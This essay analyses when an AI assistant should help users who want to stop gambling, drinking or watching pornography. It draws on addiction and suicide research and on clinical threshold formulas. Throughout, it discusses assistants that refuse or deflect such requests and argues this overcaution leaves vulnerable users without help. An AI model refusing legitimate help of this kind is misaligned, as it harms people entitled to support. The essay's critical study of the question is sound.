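
The belief that one should cope alone also helps explain why a person might write to an assistant, since asking software feels much closer to coping alone than going to a clinic does. If the assistant replies that only a professional can discuss the problem, it sends the person to the option they have already ruled out.

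Shame led the gay man to make his request, but it makes the gambler less likely ever to make one. Many people see gambling disorder as a moral weakness rather than an illness, according to *Barriers in Access to the Treatment for People with Gambling Disorders*, and the gambler probably sees himself that way too. In 2009, the psychologist Patrick Corrigan and his colleagues described a "why try" effect, in which people who apply a stereotype to themselves come to feel unworthy or incapable of the things they want and stop pursuing them. The assistant is the first thing the gambler has told about his behaviour, and if it coldly declines to discuss it, he could easily take that as confirmation that his behaviour is too disgraceful to talk about.

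No one knows how often this happens, but there is better evidence that shame matters to people in serious trouble. Anna Karlsson's *Gambling Disorder – Suicidality, Mortality and Comorbidity* (2023), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, identified internal shame and stigma from other people as important themes in how gamblers became suicidal, alongside chaotic circumstances such as eviction.

### Years of delay

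*Treatment rates and delays for mental and substance use disorders* (Birrell, Prior and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with nearly 16,000 Australians to estimate how long people wait before they first consult a doctor or other professional. The researchers projected that only 27 percent of people with a substance use disorder would ever do so, compared with 94 percent of people with a mood disorder such as depression. Among those who did seek help for substance use, half waited more than eight years. For alcohol use disorder the median wait was ten years, and only 2 percent sought help in the first year. Younger Australians were much more likely to seek treatment than people born before 1972, so the delays may be shrinking.

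*Duration of untreated illness in gambling disorder* (Grant and Chamberlain, 2023) combined data from eight drug trials and examined the 298 volunteers who had never been treated before. They had had a gambling problem for a median of six years and a mean of 8.9. In *Online Gambling among Treatment-Seeking Patients in Singapore*, 17 percent of the patients had waited more than ten years.

Grant and Chamberlain found that volunteers who had gone more than six years without treatment had about the same severity of gambling, depression and disability as the rest, and improved about as much during the trials. They had expected people who waited longer to be worse off, as they are in psychosis. The result is evidence against the idea that every year of delay makes a compulsion harder to treat. A refusal that delays the gambler's treatment by two years probably doesn't end his chance of recovery.

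He can still lose those two years. The trials measured how bad people's gambling was when they enrolled, not how much they had lost by then. Someone who loses 300 dollars a month and waits the median six years for treatment has lost 21,600 dollars, even if the treatment then works perfectly. The sample also left out anyone who never came forward or who died first.

A single bad answer can't account for a delay of six or ten years. It delays the man by a night if he asks somebody else the next morning, or by a year if he doesn't feel able to ask again until then. Nobody has measured which is more typical, though the Australian figures suggest that people don't often feel able to ask.

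### Deaths among people with gambling and alcohol problems

*Gambling disorder, increased mortality, suicidality, and associated comorbidity* (Karlsson and Håkansson, 2018) covers 2,099 people whom Swedish hospitals and specialist clinics had diagnosed with gambling disorder. Their death rate was 1.8 times that of the general population, and their suicide rate was 15 times as high, though the suicide figure is based on 21 deaths.

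A larger Norwegian study, *Association between gambling disorder and suicide mortality* (Kristensen, Baravelli and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller increase. It followed 6,899 patients and counted 37 suicides, about five times the expected number. Among patients with no other recorded psychiatric diagnosis, the rate was 2.4 times the expected rate. Kristensen and colleagues think Swedish doctors may have diagnosed mainly the most severe cases, which would explain much of the difference between the countries. In Norway, patients with gambling disorder had a suicide risk similar to that of patients with depression and lower than that of patients with alcohol dependence.

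Gambling probably contributes to these deaths, but it seems unlikely to account for all of the fifteenfold or even the fivefold difference. Karlsson, Balem and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide and Mortality in Individuals with Gambling Disorder and Matched Case controls*, compared Swedish patients with people of the same age and sex in the same municipality. Over an average of 4.6 years, 1.2 percent of the patients died by suicide, against 0.3 percent of the others. After the team adjusted for other disorders, previous self-harm and education, male patients still had about twice the risk, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Gambling may itself cause some of the depression that the team adjusted for, so the adjustment may hide part of gambling's effect. Meyer and Blosnich found the same weakness in Sullins's work on conversion practices. This objection applies less to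 the adjustment for education, and low education was the strongest predictor of suicide among the men.

*Sex-Specific Association of Alcohol Use Disorder With Suicide Mortality* (Lange, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that followed people over time. The odds of suicide were 2.7 times as high for men with alcohol use disorder as for men without it, and 2.4 times as high for women. Alcohol also causes many other deaths. In the Czech Republic, *Excess mortality in people hospitalised for alcohol use disorders* (Kážmér, Šíba and Orlíková, 2025) estimated that life expectancy at age 20 was 21 to 27 years shorter for people hospitalised for these disorders than for the general population. In Australia, *All‐cause and cause‐specific mortality* covers a broader group, 188,770 people who had been to hospital for any alcohol-related reason. Their median age at that visit was 39, and almost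 15 percent died during follow-up, which averaged less than six years.

Most of these figures describe people who had already reached a hospital or a specialist. They show how dangerous the conditions are, but not the effects of going without treatment. Untreated people may have milder problems, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that some may be in greater danger than the patients.

The Norwegian data give a rough ceiling on the average number of deaths that delaying treatment could cause. The 37 suicides occurred over about 39,000 patient-years, and at the general population's rate there would have been about seven. If gambling caused all of the other 30, and prompt treatment would have prevented every one, a year's delay would lead to about 0.8 deaths per 1,000 gamblers. The true figure for patients like these is almost certainly lower, because neither assumption is realistic.

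But that average may not apply to the man who writes on Saturday night. According to a study of 44 coroners' files on gambling-related suicides, cited by Karlsson and colleagues, the risk of suicide may be highest just after a serious loss or after the discovery of debts or crimes. Gamblers are also likely to ask for help at those times.

### What brief help achieves

Withholding an assistant's help does harm only if the help would have made a difference. The largest body of evidence on short conversations concerns drinking. In a 2018 Cochrane review, Eileen Kaner and colleagues combined trials in which doctors, nurses or other staff gave heavy drinkers brief advice, usually in general practice or an emergency department. The advice took no more than five sessions and less than an hour in total. A year later, people who had received it were drinking about 20 grams less alcohol a week than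 people who had received little or no advice, with a likely range of 12 to 28 grams. Longer counselling had little additional effect.

Twenty grams is roughly the amount of alcohol in a pint of beer. Participants had been drinking around 244 grams a week on average, so the typical reduction was about 8 percent. That is a modest benefit for one person, but a large one for something that takes a few minutes.

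The participants differ from the assistant's user, so the trials could understate or overstate how much advice would help that user. Staff found most participants by screening patients who had come in about something else, so many had no particular wish to drink less. A person who asks for help is more motivated and might gain more. But many of the trials excluded people dependent on alcohol, who may benefit less from a few minutes of advice. Some dependent drinkers also need to see a doctor before cutting down, because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous.

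The advice seems to work without a human delivering it. An earlier Cochrane review by Kaner's group (2017) covered websites, apps and other digital programmes for drinkers, and found that they reduced drinking by about 23 grams of alcohol a week. The few trials that compared digital with face-to-face help found no clear difference, although they were too small to rule one out. For smokers, a 2019 Cochrane review found that automated text messages raised the chance of quitting by about half compared with minimal support.

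There is less evidence on chatbots. In a 2021 trial, 180 adults with substance use problems were either given a version of Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, or put on a waiting list. After eight weeks, the Woebot group had cut their monthly occasions of substance use by nine and the waiting-list group by three. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. Over four weeks, Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety and, to a lesser extent, concerns about weight and body shape in people at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial did not test Therabot on addiction, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. Both trials used purpose-built products, so they are better evidence that a chatbot can help than that a general assistant will. Clinicians who reviewed general chatbots' replies to questions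 about addiction found many replies warm and a few dangerous.

Very short help can also work for gamblers. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2008) assigned 180 people with gambling problems to one of four conditions: an assessment alone, ten minutes of advice, one session of motivational therapy, or that session plus three of cognitive behavioural therapy. The advice compared the person's gambling with other people's and suggested practical ways to cut down. After six weeks, only the ten-minute group had reduced its gambling significantly more than the assessment-only group. Ten minutes was evidently enough to do some good, though its apparent advantage over four sessions may be an accident of one small trial.

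An assistant can also tell a gambler about self-exclusion, in which he asks a casino, or a national register of online betting companies, to bar him for a fixed period. Most of the patients in the Singapore study considered it the most workable way to control excessive online gambling, though this was only their opinion. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) spent up to two years following 161 people who had barred themselves from casinos in Quebec. Their urge to gamble weakened, they felt more in control, and gambling did less damage to their work and social lives. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up when things are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Self-exclusion does little to keep a gambler off unlicensed websites. But signing up is usually free and quick, and he can do it from his phone on the night he asks for help. If the assistant refuses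 to discuss gambling, he may not learn that self-exclusion exists.

On these figures, a person who is refused help once usually misses out on a small benefit. A heavy drinker, for example, might have drunk a pint less a week. A few people will lose much more, because the conversation would have led them to block their accounts or see a doctor years earlier than they otherwise would.

### Whether other help makes refusal cheap

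A developer could accept all this and still argue that refusing does little harm, because doctors, helplines and support groups already offer better help. Full treatment does appear worthwhile. Trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for gambling show large effects at the end of treatment, though many patients drop out and there are few long-term studies.

The argument is sound for some users. A woman who already sees an addiction counsellor loses little if an assistant tells her to raise the matter at her next appointment. The same is true of a man who has a doctor he trusts, can pay for treatment and isn't very afraid of being recognized in the waiting room. People with mild problems may well recover whatever the assistant tells them. But in the American survey, only about 14 percent of people with a substance use disorder had received treatment or other support in the past year, so an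 assistant that assumes its user has help elsewhere will usually be wrong.

Treatment is hard to get even in countries with generous public health care. Norwegian patients pay at most around 290 euros a year for public treatment, but in one survey only 37 percent of the country's addiction clinics specifically offered treatment for gambling. Kristensen and colleagues report that a median of 978 people a year received formal treatment in Norway, which has about 23,000 problem gamblers.

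Seeing a doctor also doesn't mean that the doctor knows about the problem. Lange and colleagues cite research showing that more than 80 percent of people who die by suicide had been in contact with the health system during the previous year. Gamblers may be less likely to have had this contact. Karlsson and colleagues describe a study of 17 people with gambling disorder in Hong Kong who died by suicide. All had unmanageable debts and most had depression, but none had sought psychiatric care. A second study, from Canada, found that problem gamblers who died by suicide were much less likely than others to have contacted health services beforehand.

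The argument for only referring people elsewhere is weakest for those who are afraid of exposure. A nurse who takes drugs from the ward may expect to lose her licence if she tells a colleague, and a father in a custody dispute may not want a diagnosis on his medical record. Telling them that help is available doesn't remove their reason for avoiding it. A conversation with an assistant feels more private, even if the company keeps a record of it. Brenda Curtis, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Filter that generative systems are cheap, accessible and anonymous, and that this matters especially where there is stigma. The British charity Cranstoun helped to develop a chatbot called Drugbot for people its ordinary services don't reach because of stigma, distance or opening hours. Drugbot answers their questions first and guides them towards human support once they trust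 it, whereas a referral alone requires trust from the start, which these people are least able to give.

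## Self-described pornography addiction, where either mistake is possible

An assistant has most of what it needs to answer the gay man and the gambler once it knows which desire each wants to suppress. It needs to know more when someone reports a pornography addiction. Two men might both write "I am addicted to porn." One watches for ten minutes twice a month, believes it is a sin and hates himself afterwards. The other watches for four hours a night, has had two warnings at work for falling asleep, and has deleted and reopened the same accounts a dozen times.

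The assistant makes the error of mistaken suppression if it gives the occasional viewer a plan for beating an addiction, and the error of mistaken refusal if it tells the heavy viewer that most men watch pornography and he has nothing to be ashamed of.

### A diagnosis with an exception for moral distress

Psychiatrists have long disagreed about whether people can be addicted to sex. The American Psychiatric Association introduced the term "sexual addiction" in the revised third edition of its diagnostic manual, dropped it from the fourth for lack of data, and left a proposed "hypersexual disorder" out of the fifth. The World Health Organization did include compulsive sexual behaviour disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), but classes it as an impulse-control disorder, not an addiction. Compulsive use of pornography is one of the disorder's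 most common forms.

The criteria appear in a treatment guideline by Turner, Briken and colleagues (2022), *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment*. The person must have failed over an extended period, such as six months or more, to control intense and repetitive sexual urges. At least one of four things must also be true:

- Sex has become so central that the person neglects their health, interests or responsibilities.
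- They have tried many times to cut down and failed.
- They carry on despite consequences such as a broken relationship or trouble at work.
- They carry on although they get little or no satisfaction from it.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment. Distress that comes entirely from moral judgements and disapproval does not meet this requirement. According to Turner and colleagues, no other diagnosis has an explicit rule of this kind.

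The occasional viewer has tried to stop many times over several years, and he is miserable. A clinician who took his account at face value could find that he meets most of the diagnostic criteria, and the exception for moral distress may be all that keeps him from a diagnosis. Under the American diagnostic manual of 1980, by contrast, a gay patient's unhappiness about his orientation was part of what made it a disorder.

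But the exception covers only distress that is *entirely* moral, so the heavy viewer still qualifies even if he also thinks pornography is wrong. It also mentions only distress, and a person can meet the requirement through impairment instead. Suppose a man watches once a month and his wife moves out when she discovers it. His relationship has suffered, but only because she disapproves, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that meets the requirement.

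### How disapproval can feel like addiction

The exception reflects research that Grubbs, Perry and colleagues (2019) brought together in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*. *Moral incongruence* is distress from doing what one believes is wrong, regardless of how much one does it or what effect it has. In their model, people can come to feel addicted to pornography in two ways.

Some people call themselves addicted to pornography because they have lost control of their use. They watch more than they mean to, cannot cut down, and suffer as their work or relationships deteriorate. Others believe that pornography is wrong and watch it anyway. The conflict distresses them, and they need to explain why they keep doing something they condemn. Addiction is a readily available explanation, even for those who watch rarely.

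The disapproval is often religious, but need not be. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) lists worry about sexual exploitation among the sources of disapproval. Moral incongruence therefore isn't the same as stigma-induced disavowal. A man who decides not to watch after reading about how some performers are treated is acting on a conviction, and an assistant has no good reason to talk him out of it.

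Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, studied 464 people who sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. The 114 non-religious people spent more time watching pornography than the 350 religious people, but the religious people scored higher on a sexual compulsivity questionnaire, as the model would lead one to expect. Yet within the religious group, the people with the highest compulsivity scores also watched more than those with the lowest, so their scores did not reflect belief alone.

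### What predicts the label

The largest dataset comes from the International Sex Survey, an online study of 82,243 adults in 42 countries. Participants rated their agreement with the sentence "I am addicted to porn" on a seven-point scale. In *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations*, Bőthe, Nagy and colleagues (2024) report how strongly these ratings correlated with other answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.69 with a detailed questionnaire about loss of control and its consequences, 0.51 with how often people watched, and only 0.17 with the belief that pornography is wrong.

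The low figure is partly to be expected even if the model is right, because someone who disapproves of pornography and never watches it has nothing to feel addicted to. Among people who do watch, disapproval should matter more the more they watch. Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use*, using 66,994 participants from the same survey in 34 countries. Frequent viewers were more likely to feel addicted, and this link was stronger among people who disapproved more. The pattern held across countries, genders and religious affiliations.

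So both routes appear to be real, but feeling addicted is much more strongly associated with heavy use and poor control than with disapproval alone. This counts against the popular idea that "porn addiction" is just religious guilt. But the questionnaire about control relies on self-report, and a man who has decided he is an addict may answer to match that belief. The correlation with frequency is less vulnerable to this bias.

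In a recent meta-analysis, *Psychological correlates of problematic pornography use*, Sheikhi, Mohammadkhani and Akbari (2026) combined 97 articles covering 121,728 people. Problematic use correlated at 0.54 with both craving and sexual shame, and at 0.27 with moral disapproval. Results varied so much between studies that a new study of disapproval could plausibly find anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. They also sorted the questionnaires into those mainly about control and those mainly about distress, expecting the distress questionnaires to correlate more strongly with religiousness. They report in their summary that this tended to happen, but their subgroup figures show the opposite, with a correlation of 0.12 for the distress questionnaires and 0.44 for the control ones. They conclude, reasonably, that the data do not reveal two cleanly separate types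 of people.

### What the label predicts later

Two studies bear on whether calling oneself an addict makes things worse. In a 2015 study, Joshua Grubbs and colleagues followed 106 American students for a year. Those who felt more addicted at the start were more distressed at the end, even after the team accounted for their earlier distress and how much pornography they watched. In a 2018 study, the same group found little evidence that feeling addicted predicted how much pornography people later watched.

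These results suggest that the label may add to a person's unhappiness without helping much to predict his future behaviour. They are weak evidence, though, because the group of students was small and distress is part of how researchers define feeling addicted. *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction in Romanian Adults* (2026) lists emotional distress about one's use as one of the concept's three components, along with perceived loss of control and disruption or effort. If a questionnaire includes questions about feeling ashamed or depressed after watching, high scorers will tend to be unhappy whether or not the label affects them.

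### Why estimates of the problem differ fivefold

The International Sex Survey included three questionnaires about problematic pornography use. The share of participants who scored above the cutoff for being at risk ranged from 3.2 to 16.6 percent, depending on the questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Score that counts as at risk | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale: 18 questions, each scored 1 to 7 | 76 out of 126 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
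| Its short version: 6 questions, each scored 1 to 7 | 20 out of 42 | 9.8% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Brief Pornography Screen: 5 questions, each scored 0 to 2 | 4 out of 10 | 16.6% | 28.9% | 7.0% |

The same people answered the questionnaires in the same sitting, so the difference lies in the questionnaires. A person counts as at risk on the long scale only if their answers average more than 4 out of 7. On the Brief Pornography Screen, answering "occasionally" to four of the five questions is enough. Clinicians use a short screen to find people who need a proper assessment, so it is meant to include some who turn out to be fine.

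The screen may also flag more people like the occasional viewer. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with moral disapproval, compared with 0.08 for the long scale, probably because its questions concentrate on craving and failed attempts to stop. A man who believes he should never watch will have more failed attempts to stop than a man who has set himself no limit.

The cutoff researchers choose matters even within one questionnaire. *How much online pornography is too much?* describes a sample in which 19.4 percent of people scored at or above the midpoint of the long scale, but only 1.5 percent scored near the top.

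Other estimates rest on behaviour alone. Turner and colleagues describe a study of more than 8,000 German men in which 12 percent counted as hypersexual because they had more than seven orgasms a week, whether or not this bothered them. When another German team surveyed 4,633 people using the ICD-11 guidelines, 3.2 percent of men and 1.8 percent of women had met the criteria for the disorder in the past year. Estimates that don't strictly assess distress are easily mistaken for rates of the disorder. Turner and colleagues give ranges of 8 to 13 percent for men and 5 to 7 percent for women, and warn that the studies behind them did not strictly assess distress. *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* (2025) gives the same ranges as the share of people who meet the diagnostic criteria.

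The International Sex Survey cannot establish how common the problem is in any country. *International Sex Survey* (Bőthe, Koós and colleagues, 2021) describes how recruitment was planned through advertisements on popular news websites. About three quarters of the participants had been to college or university, and people who choose to answer a long questionnaire about sex may differ from those who don't. Among the countries with more than a thousand participants, 1.0 percent of participants in Italy were at risk according to the long scale, compared with 11.4 percent in Taiwan, and some of that gap may come from who saw the advertisements.

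In the survey, only 4 to 10 percent of those at risk, depending on the questionnaire, had ever sought treatment for their pornography use. Another 21 to 37 percent had wanted treatment but had not sought it, for reasons such as cost. Some of them will ask an AI assistant for help instead.

### Patients with ordinary behaviour

Clinics see both kinds of men. In 2013 James Cantor, a psychologist in Toronto, and his colleagues described the people who came to them about hypersexuality. Some masturbated to pornography for hours to avoid work or other duties. Others felt intense guilt about unremarkable sexual behavior. A third group, whom the team called "designated patients", came because a partner thought they had a problem.

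The team later reviewed the charts of 115 consecutive male patients. The men who used masturbation as avoidance were more anxious than the others and had more trouble reaching orgasm. The designated patients were less likely than the others to report problems with drugs, work or money, as one would expect if someone else's disapproval had brought them in. All the patients came from one clinic, and the staff who assessed them sorted them into types, so the review doesn't establish how common each type is elsewhere. It does show that a man may see a specialist without having a compulsion.

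People can find the label "addicted" online before they see a clinician. Fernandez, Kuss and Griffiths (2021), in *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience*, read the journals of 104 men on a forum for people giving up pornography. Eighty of the men called themselves addicted. The forum's homepage links to videos and articles about the harms of pornography and recovery from them, so some members may have learned to call themselves addicted there. Forty-two men reported erectile difficulties, and ten reported depression. Some users who say "I am addicted" may therefore be raising a sexual or medical worry that neither reassurance nor a blocking app would address.

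### Objections to dividing people by route

Critics have given several reasons why it would be a mistake for a clinician or an assistant to use the model as a shortcut, deciding which route a person took and helping only those who have lost control.

People whose distress is moral still suffer. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, a collection of personal accounts, one woman in conflict with her own beliefs described feeling "restless, guilty, disgusted with myself, bored, lonely". The distress may also affect the body. Huțul, Karner-Huțuleac and colleagues (2026), in *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms*, surveyed 321 Romanian adults and found that problematic use was linked, through difficulty managing emotions, to physical complaints that often accompany stress. This indirect link appeared only among people who strongly disapproved of pornography.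 The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show what caused what, but it gives no reason to think moral distress is trivial.

Many people also feel addicted because of both compulsion and moral conflict. Lewczuk, Glica and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model* that poor self-regulation, habits of use and moral incongruence each contributed separately to feeling addicted. *Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, a reply to Grubbs and colleagues, questions whether the two conditions are as distinct in theory as the model suggests. Grubbs and colleagues allow that someone can have both, as do Shane Kraus and Patricia Sweeney, who have written about telling the two apart in treatment.

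Moral distress therefore does not rule out a disorder. Consider a devout Muslim who drinks a bottle of vodka a day and would be ashamed of a single glass. Nobody would conclude from his shame that he isn't dependent on alcohol. Likewise, an assistant shouldn't rule out compulsion because a heavy pornography viewer mentions his church.

These objections are sound reasons not to use the model to sort people, but they don't refute the model. Some people do feel addicted mainly because they disapprove of what they do. However, finding that someone disapproves of their behavior doesn't rule out compulsion.

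### What treatment achieves

Few good trials exist. The best-known ones tested *acceptance and commitment therapy*, in which people learn to notice an urge or a painful thought without obeying or fighting it, and to act on what they care about. In 2010 Michael Twohig and Jesse Crosby gave eight sessions to six men in Utah, who cut their viewing by 85 percent. In 2016 they published a randomised trial in which 28 men received twelve sessions, either immediately or after a wait. Viewing fell by 93 percent in the treated group and by 21 percent in the waiting group. After everyone had been treated, 54 percent had stopped completely. Three months later, 35 percent were still not watching at all, and total viewing was 86 percent below where it had started.

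Those are very large effects, but they come from a few dozen volunteers who reported their own viewing, and the comparison was with a waiting list rather than another treatment. *Online Porn Addiction*, a 2019 review, found no other randomised trial and described the participants as a very specific population. Many were members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which condemns pornography.

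Cognitive behavioural therapy has some support too. In 2019 Jonas Hallberg and colleagues in Sweden reported a trial with 137 men who met the proposed criteria for hypersexual disorder. Seven weeks of group therapy reduced their symptoms more than waiting did, and the benefit lasted at least six months. Turner and colleagues recommend psychotherapy and education for every patient, and adding drugs such as certain antidepressants or naltrexone depending on severity. No drug has formal approval for the disorder.

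The trial closest to what an assistant could offer tested an online programme without a therapist. *Hands-off* (Bőthe, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) assigned 264 people to six weekly modules or a waiting list. The modules covered risky situations, cravings, habits, negative thoughts and preventing relapse. The programme group's average score on the long scale fell from 85 to 64, below the at-risk threshold, while the waiting group's average stayed at about 80.

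The programme's result is based on only 13 people. Of the 123 offered it, 89 percent did not complete the final questionnaire and a third did not finish even one module, so the trial is better evidence that people abandon unguided self-help than that it works. Those who stayed had reported weaker cravings at the start than those who left, and so may have needed the programme least.

### Whether the same help serves both men

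In the online trial, people who finished the programme watched less pornography and felt less addicted, but their moral disapproval didn't fall. On average it rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The programme wasn't designed to change anyone's beliefs, and with so few people the result is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that practical help with behaviour can ease the feeling of addiction without changing a person's values.

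For someone who disapproves of pornography, watching less also narrows the gap between belief and behaviour. The occasional viewer could therefore benefit from some of the same techniques as the heavy viewer, such as keeping his phone out of the bedroom. Acceptance and commitment therapy seems particularly suitable for both, because the therapist can work with the shame as well as the urge without needing to decide whether the patient is an addict. The trials in Utah may have succeeded partly because the men had strong values to act on. Researchers would have to compare results for people with high and low disapproval to find out, but the existing trials are far too small.

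The two viewers should still have different goals. The heavy viewer has succeeded if he sleeps and keeps his job, even if he sometimes watches. Measuring success in days without pornography could make things worse for the occasional viewer, because he already treats each lapse as proof of a disease. He may get more from talking through what he believes, perhaps with someone from his own faith, and from learning that failing to live up to a belief twice a month isn't an illness. Tracking lapses is even riskier if his guilt is part of a religious form of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

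### What an assistant may infer from "I am addicted"

In an online survey of 2,075 American adults cited by Turner and colleagues, 11 percent of men and 3 percent of women agreed that they were addicted to pornography. The German survey found the ICD-11 disorder in 3.2 percent of men over a year. If both figures described the same population, and every man with the disorder also called himself addicted, roughly three in ten men who call themselves addicted would have it.

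That estimate could be too high or too low. Some people with the disorder have trouble with paid sex or casual partners rather than pornography, which would lower the proportion. But agreeing with a sentence in a survey is much easier than asking for help, so the proportion is probably higher among people who write to an assistant. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the estimate as the person says more.

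The assistant can reasonably infer that the user is unhappy about his viewing and believes he has lost control of it. He probably also watches more than most people, since believing oneself addicted correlates with viewing frequency, though far from perfectly. That is enough reason to take the request seriously and not reply that pornography is normal.

When a man says he is addicted to pornography, the assistant should not infer from this that he has a disorder or watches a lot, or that he is merely ashamed, even if he also mentions God. The number of hours he watches, and any losses he would have suffered even if nobody disapproved, are much better evidence. His failed attempts to stop mean little until the assistant knows what he was trying to do. "I relapsed again" could mean that he watched one video after a month without any, or that he stayed up all night watching for the fifth night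 in a row.

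## Weighing the two mistakes: costs, probabilities and the point at which to help

Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "I keep doing this and I need to stop," without saying what "this" is or how it has harmed them. The assistant has to reply, and it could mistake shame for compulsion or compulsion for shame. How confident it should be before treating the case as a compulsion depends on how bad each mistake would be. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to prescribe a drug that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't.

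### The loss table

A loss table lists the harm from each possible response in each situation. In this table, p is the probability that the user has a compulsion, S is the harm from mistaken suppression, and R is the harm from mistaken refusal.

| Response | Cost if the user has a compulsion | Cost if the desire is harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the case as a compulsion | 0 | S | (1 − p) × S |
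| Refuse, deflect or reassure | R | 0 | p × R |

The zero in the bottom row makes flat refusal look better than it is, because a man who is ashamed of a harmless desire gains nothing from being turned away. The zero is more accurate for reassurance.

Treating the case as a compulsion has the lower average cost when (1 − p) × S is less than p × R. Rearranging gives:

p > S / (S + R)

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 percent. The assistant needs to be more than 75 percent sure of a compulsion before helping if mistaken suppression is three times as bad as mistaken refusal, but only more than 25 percent sure if mistaken refusal is three times as bad.

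The formula comes from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published a threshold for treating patients in 1975 and developed the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They compared the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, B, with the harm of treating one who doesn't, H, and derived the threshold 1 / (1 + B/H). Replacing B with R and H with S gives the formula used here.

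R is easy to overestimate. A gambler can lose his house, but R covers only the losses that the assistant's help would have prevented, and brief help often fails. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes don't work. Suppose the two mistakes would be equally bad if help always worked, but it works only a quarter of the time. Refusing then does a quarter as much harm, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Likewise, S covers only the harm that the assistant's answer adds to whatever harm a man's family and church have already done.

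### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose 20 percent of the people who send a certain kind of request have a compulsion. A cue, such as a mention of missed work, appears in 80 percent of messages from people with a compulsion and 20 percent of messages from everyone else. Out of 100 users, 16 of the 20 with a compulsion show the cue, and so do 16 of the other 80. When the cue is present, p is therefore 16 out of 32, or 0.5. The cue is four times as common among people with a compulsion, but p is only 0.5 because people without one outnumber them four to one.

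If S is now 6 and R is 4, the threshold is 0.6. At p = 0.5, treating the case as a compulsion does an average harm of 3, and refusing does an average harm of 2. Refusing does less harm on average, but it still fails the 16 of those 32 users who needed help. Anyone who finds that unacceptable either thinks R should be higher or wants a better option than these two.

A third response might be better: the assistant gives practical help with the behaviour without agreeing that the desire is a disorder. Suppose this costs 1 for either kind of user. A person with a compulsion gets slightly less than the best possible help, and a person with a harmless desire gets some advice they didn't need.

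| Probability of a compulsion | Treat as a compulsion | Refuse or reassure | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 1 |

The third response is expected to do the least harm when p is between 0.25 and about 0.83. Below that range, the assistant can be confident enough to say plainly that the desire does no harm. Above it, the assistant does better to treat the case as a compulsion.

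The third response can be an improvement only if its expected loss is below 2.4. At p = 0.6, the other two responses each have an expected loss of 2.4, and at any other probability one of them has a lower expected loss than that. The general limit is S × R / (S + R).

### Refusing is not abstaining

Engineers have studied a similar choice for machines. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that has a *reject option*, meaning it can decline to classify an input such as a smudged letter. If a wrong guess is four times as bad as declining, the system should guess only when it is at least 75 percent sure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recommends the option for safety-critical uses, where errors can cause serious losses.

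Refusing to help differs from using the reject option, though a developer could easily confuse the two. A machine that rejects a smudged letter can pass it to a clerk, so rejection costs about the same whatever the letter was. When an assistant turns the gambler away, there may be nobody to take over. In the example, refusing him costs 4 if he has a compulsion and nothing if he doesn't, so the assistant is guessing which kind of user he is. The third response is closer to Chow's reject option, because its cost doesn't depend on whether the gambler has a compulsion.

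Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

An assistant's estimate of p could be badly wrong because nobody knows the base rate among people who write to assistants. If the base rate in the example were 5 percent rather than 20, the same cue would put p at about 0.17, and if it were 50 percent, p would be 0.8. Treating the case as a compulsion would cost almost 5 on average with the low base rate and 1.2 with the high one, while the third response would cost 1 with either. Reassurance would have a slightly lower average cost with the low base rate, at 0.7, but an assistant that doesn't know the base rate loses little by choosing the third response.

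### What one question is worth

An assistant can also ask the user a question before deciding whether to help. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper describes a similar choice for doctors, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. In between, the doctor should test and act on the result. A test is worth running only if some result would change what the doctor does.

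Suppose p is 0.5 and the assistant asks how long the behaviour usually goes on compared with what the person intended. If 80 percent of people with a compulsion and 20 percent of the others answer "far longer", and these rates don't depend on the first cue, then p rises to 0.8 after that answer and falls to 0.2 after any other.

If the assistant can only treat or refuse, it should treat after the first answer, at an average cost of 1.2, and refuse after the second, at an average cost of 0.8. The two answers are equally likely, so asking first gives an average cost of 1, compared with 2 for refusing without asking. If asking has no cost, the question is useful whenever p starts between about 0.27 and 0.86, because outside that range neither answer would change the reply.

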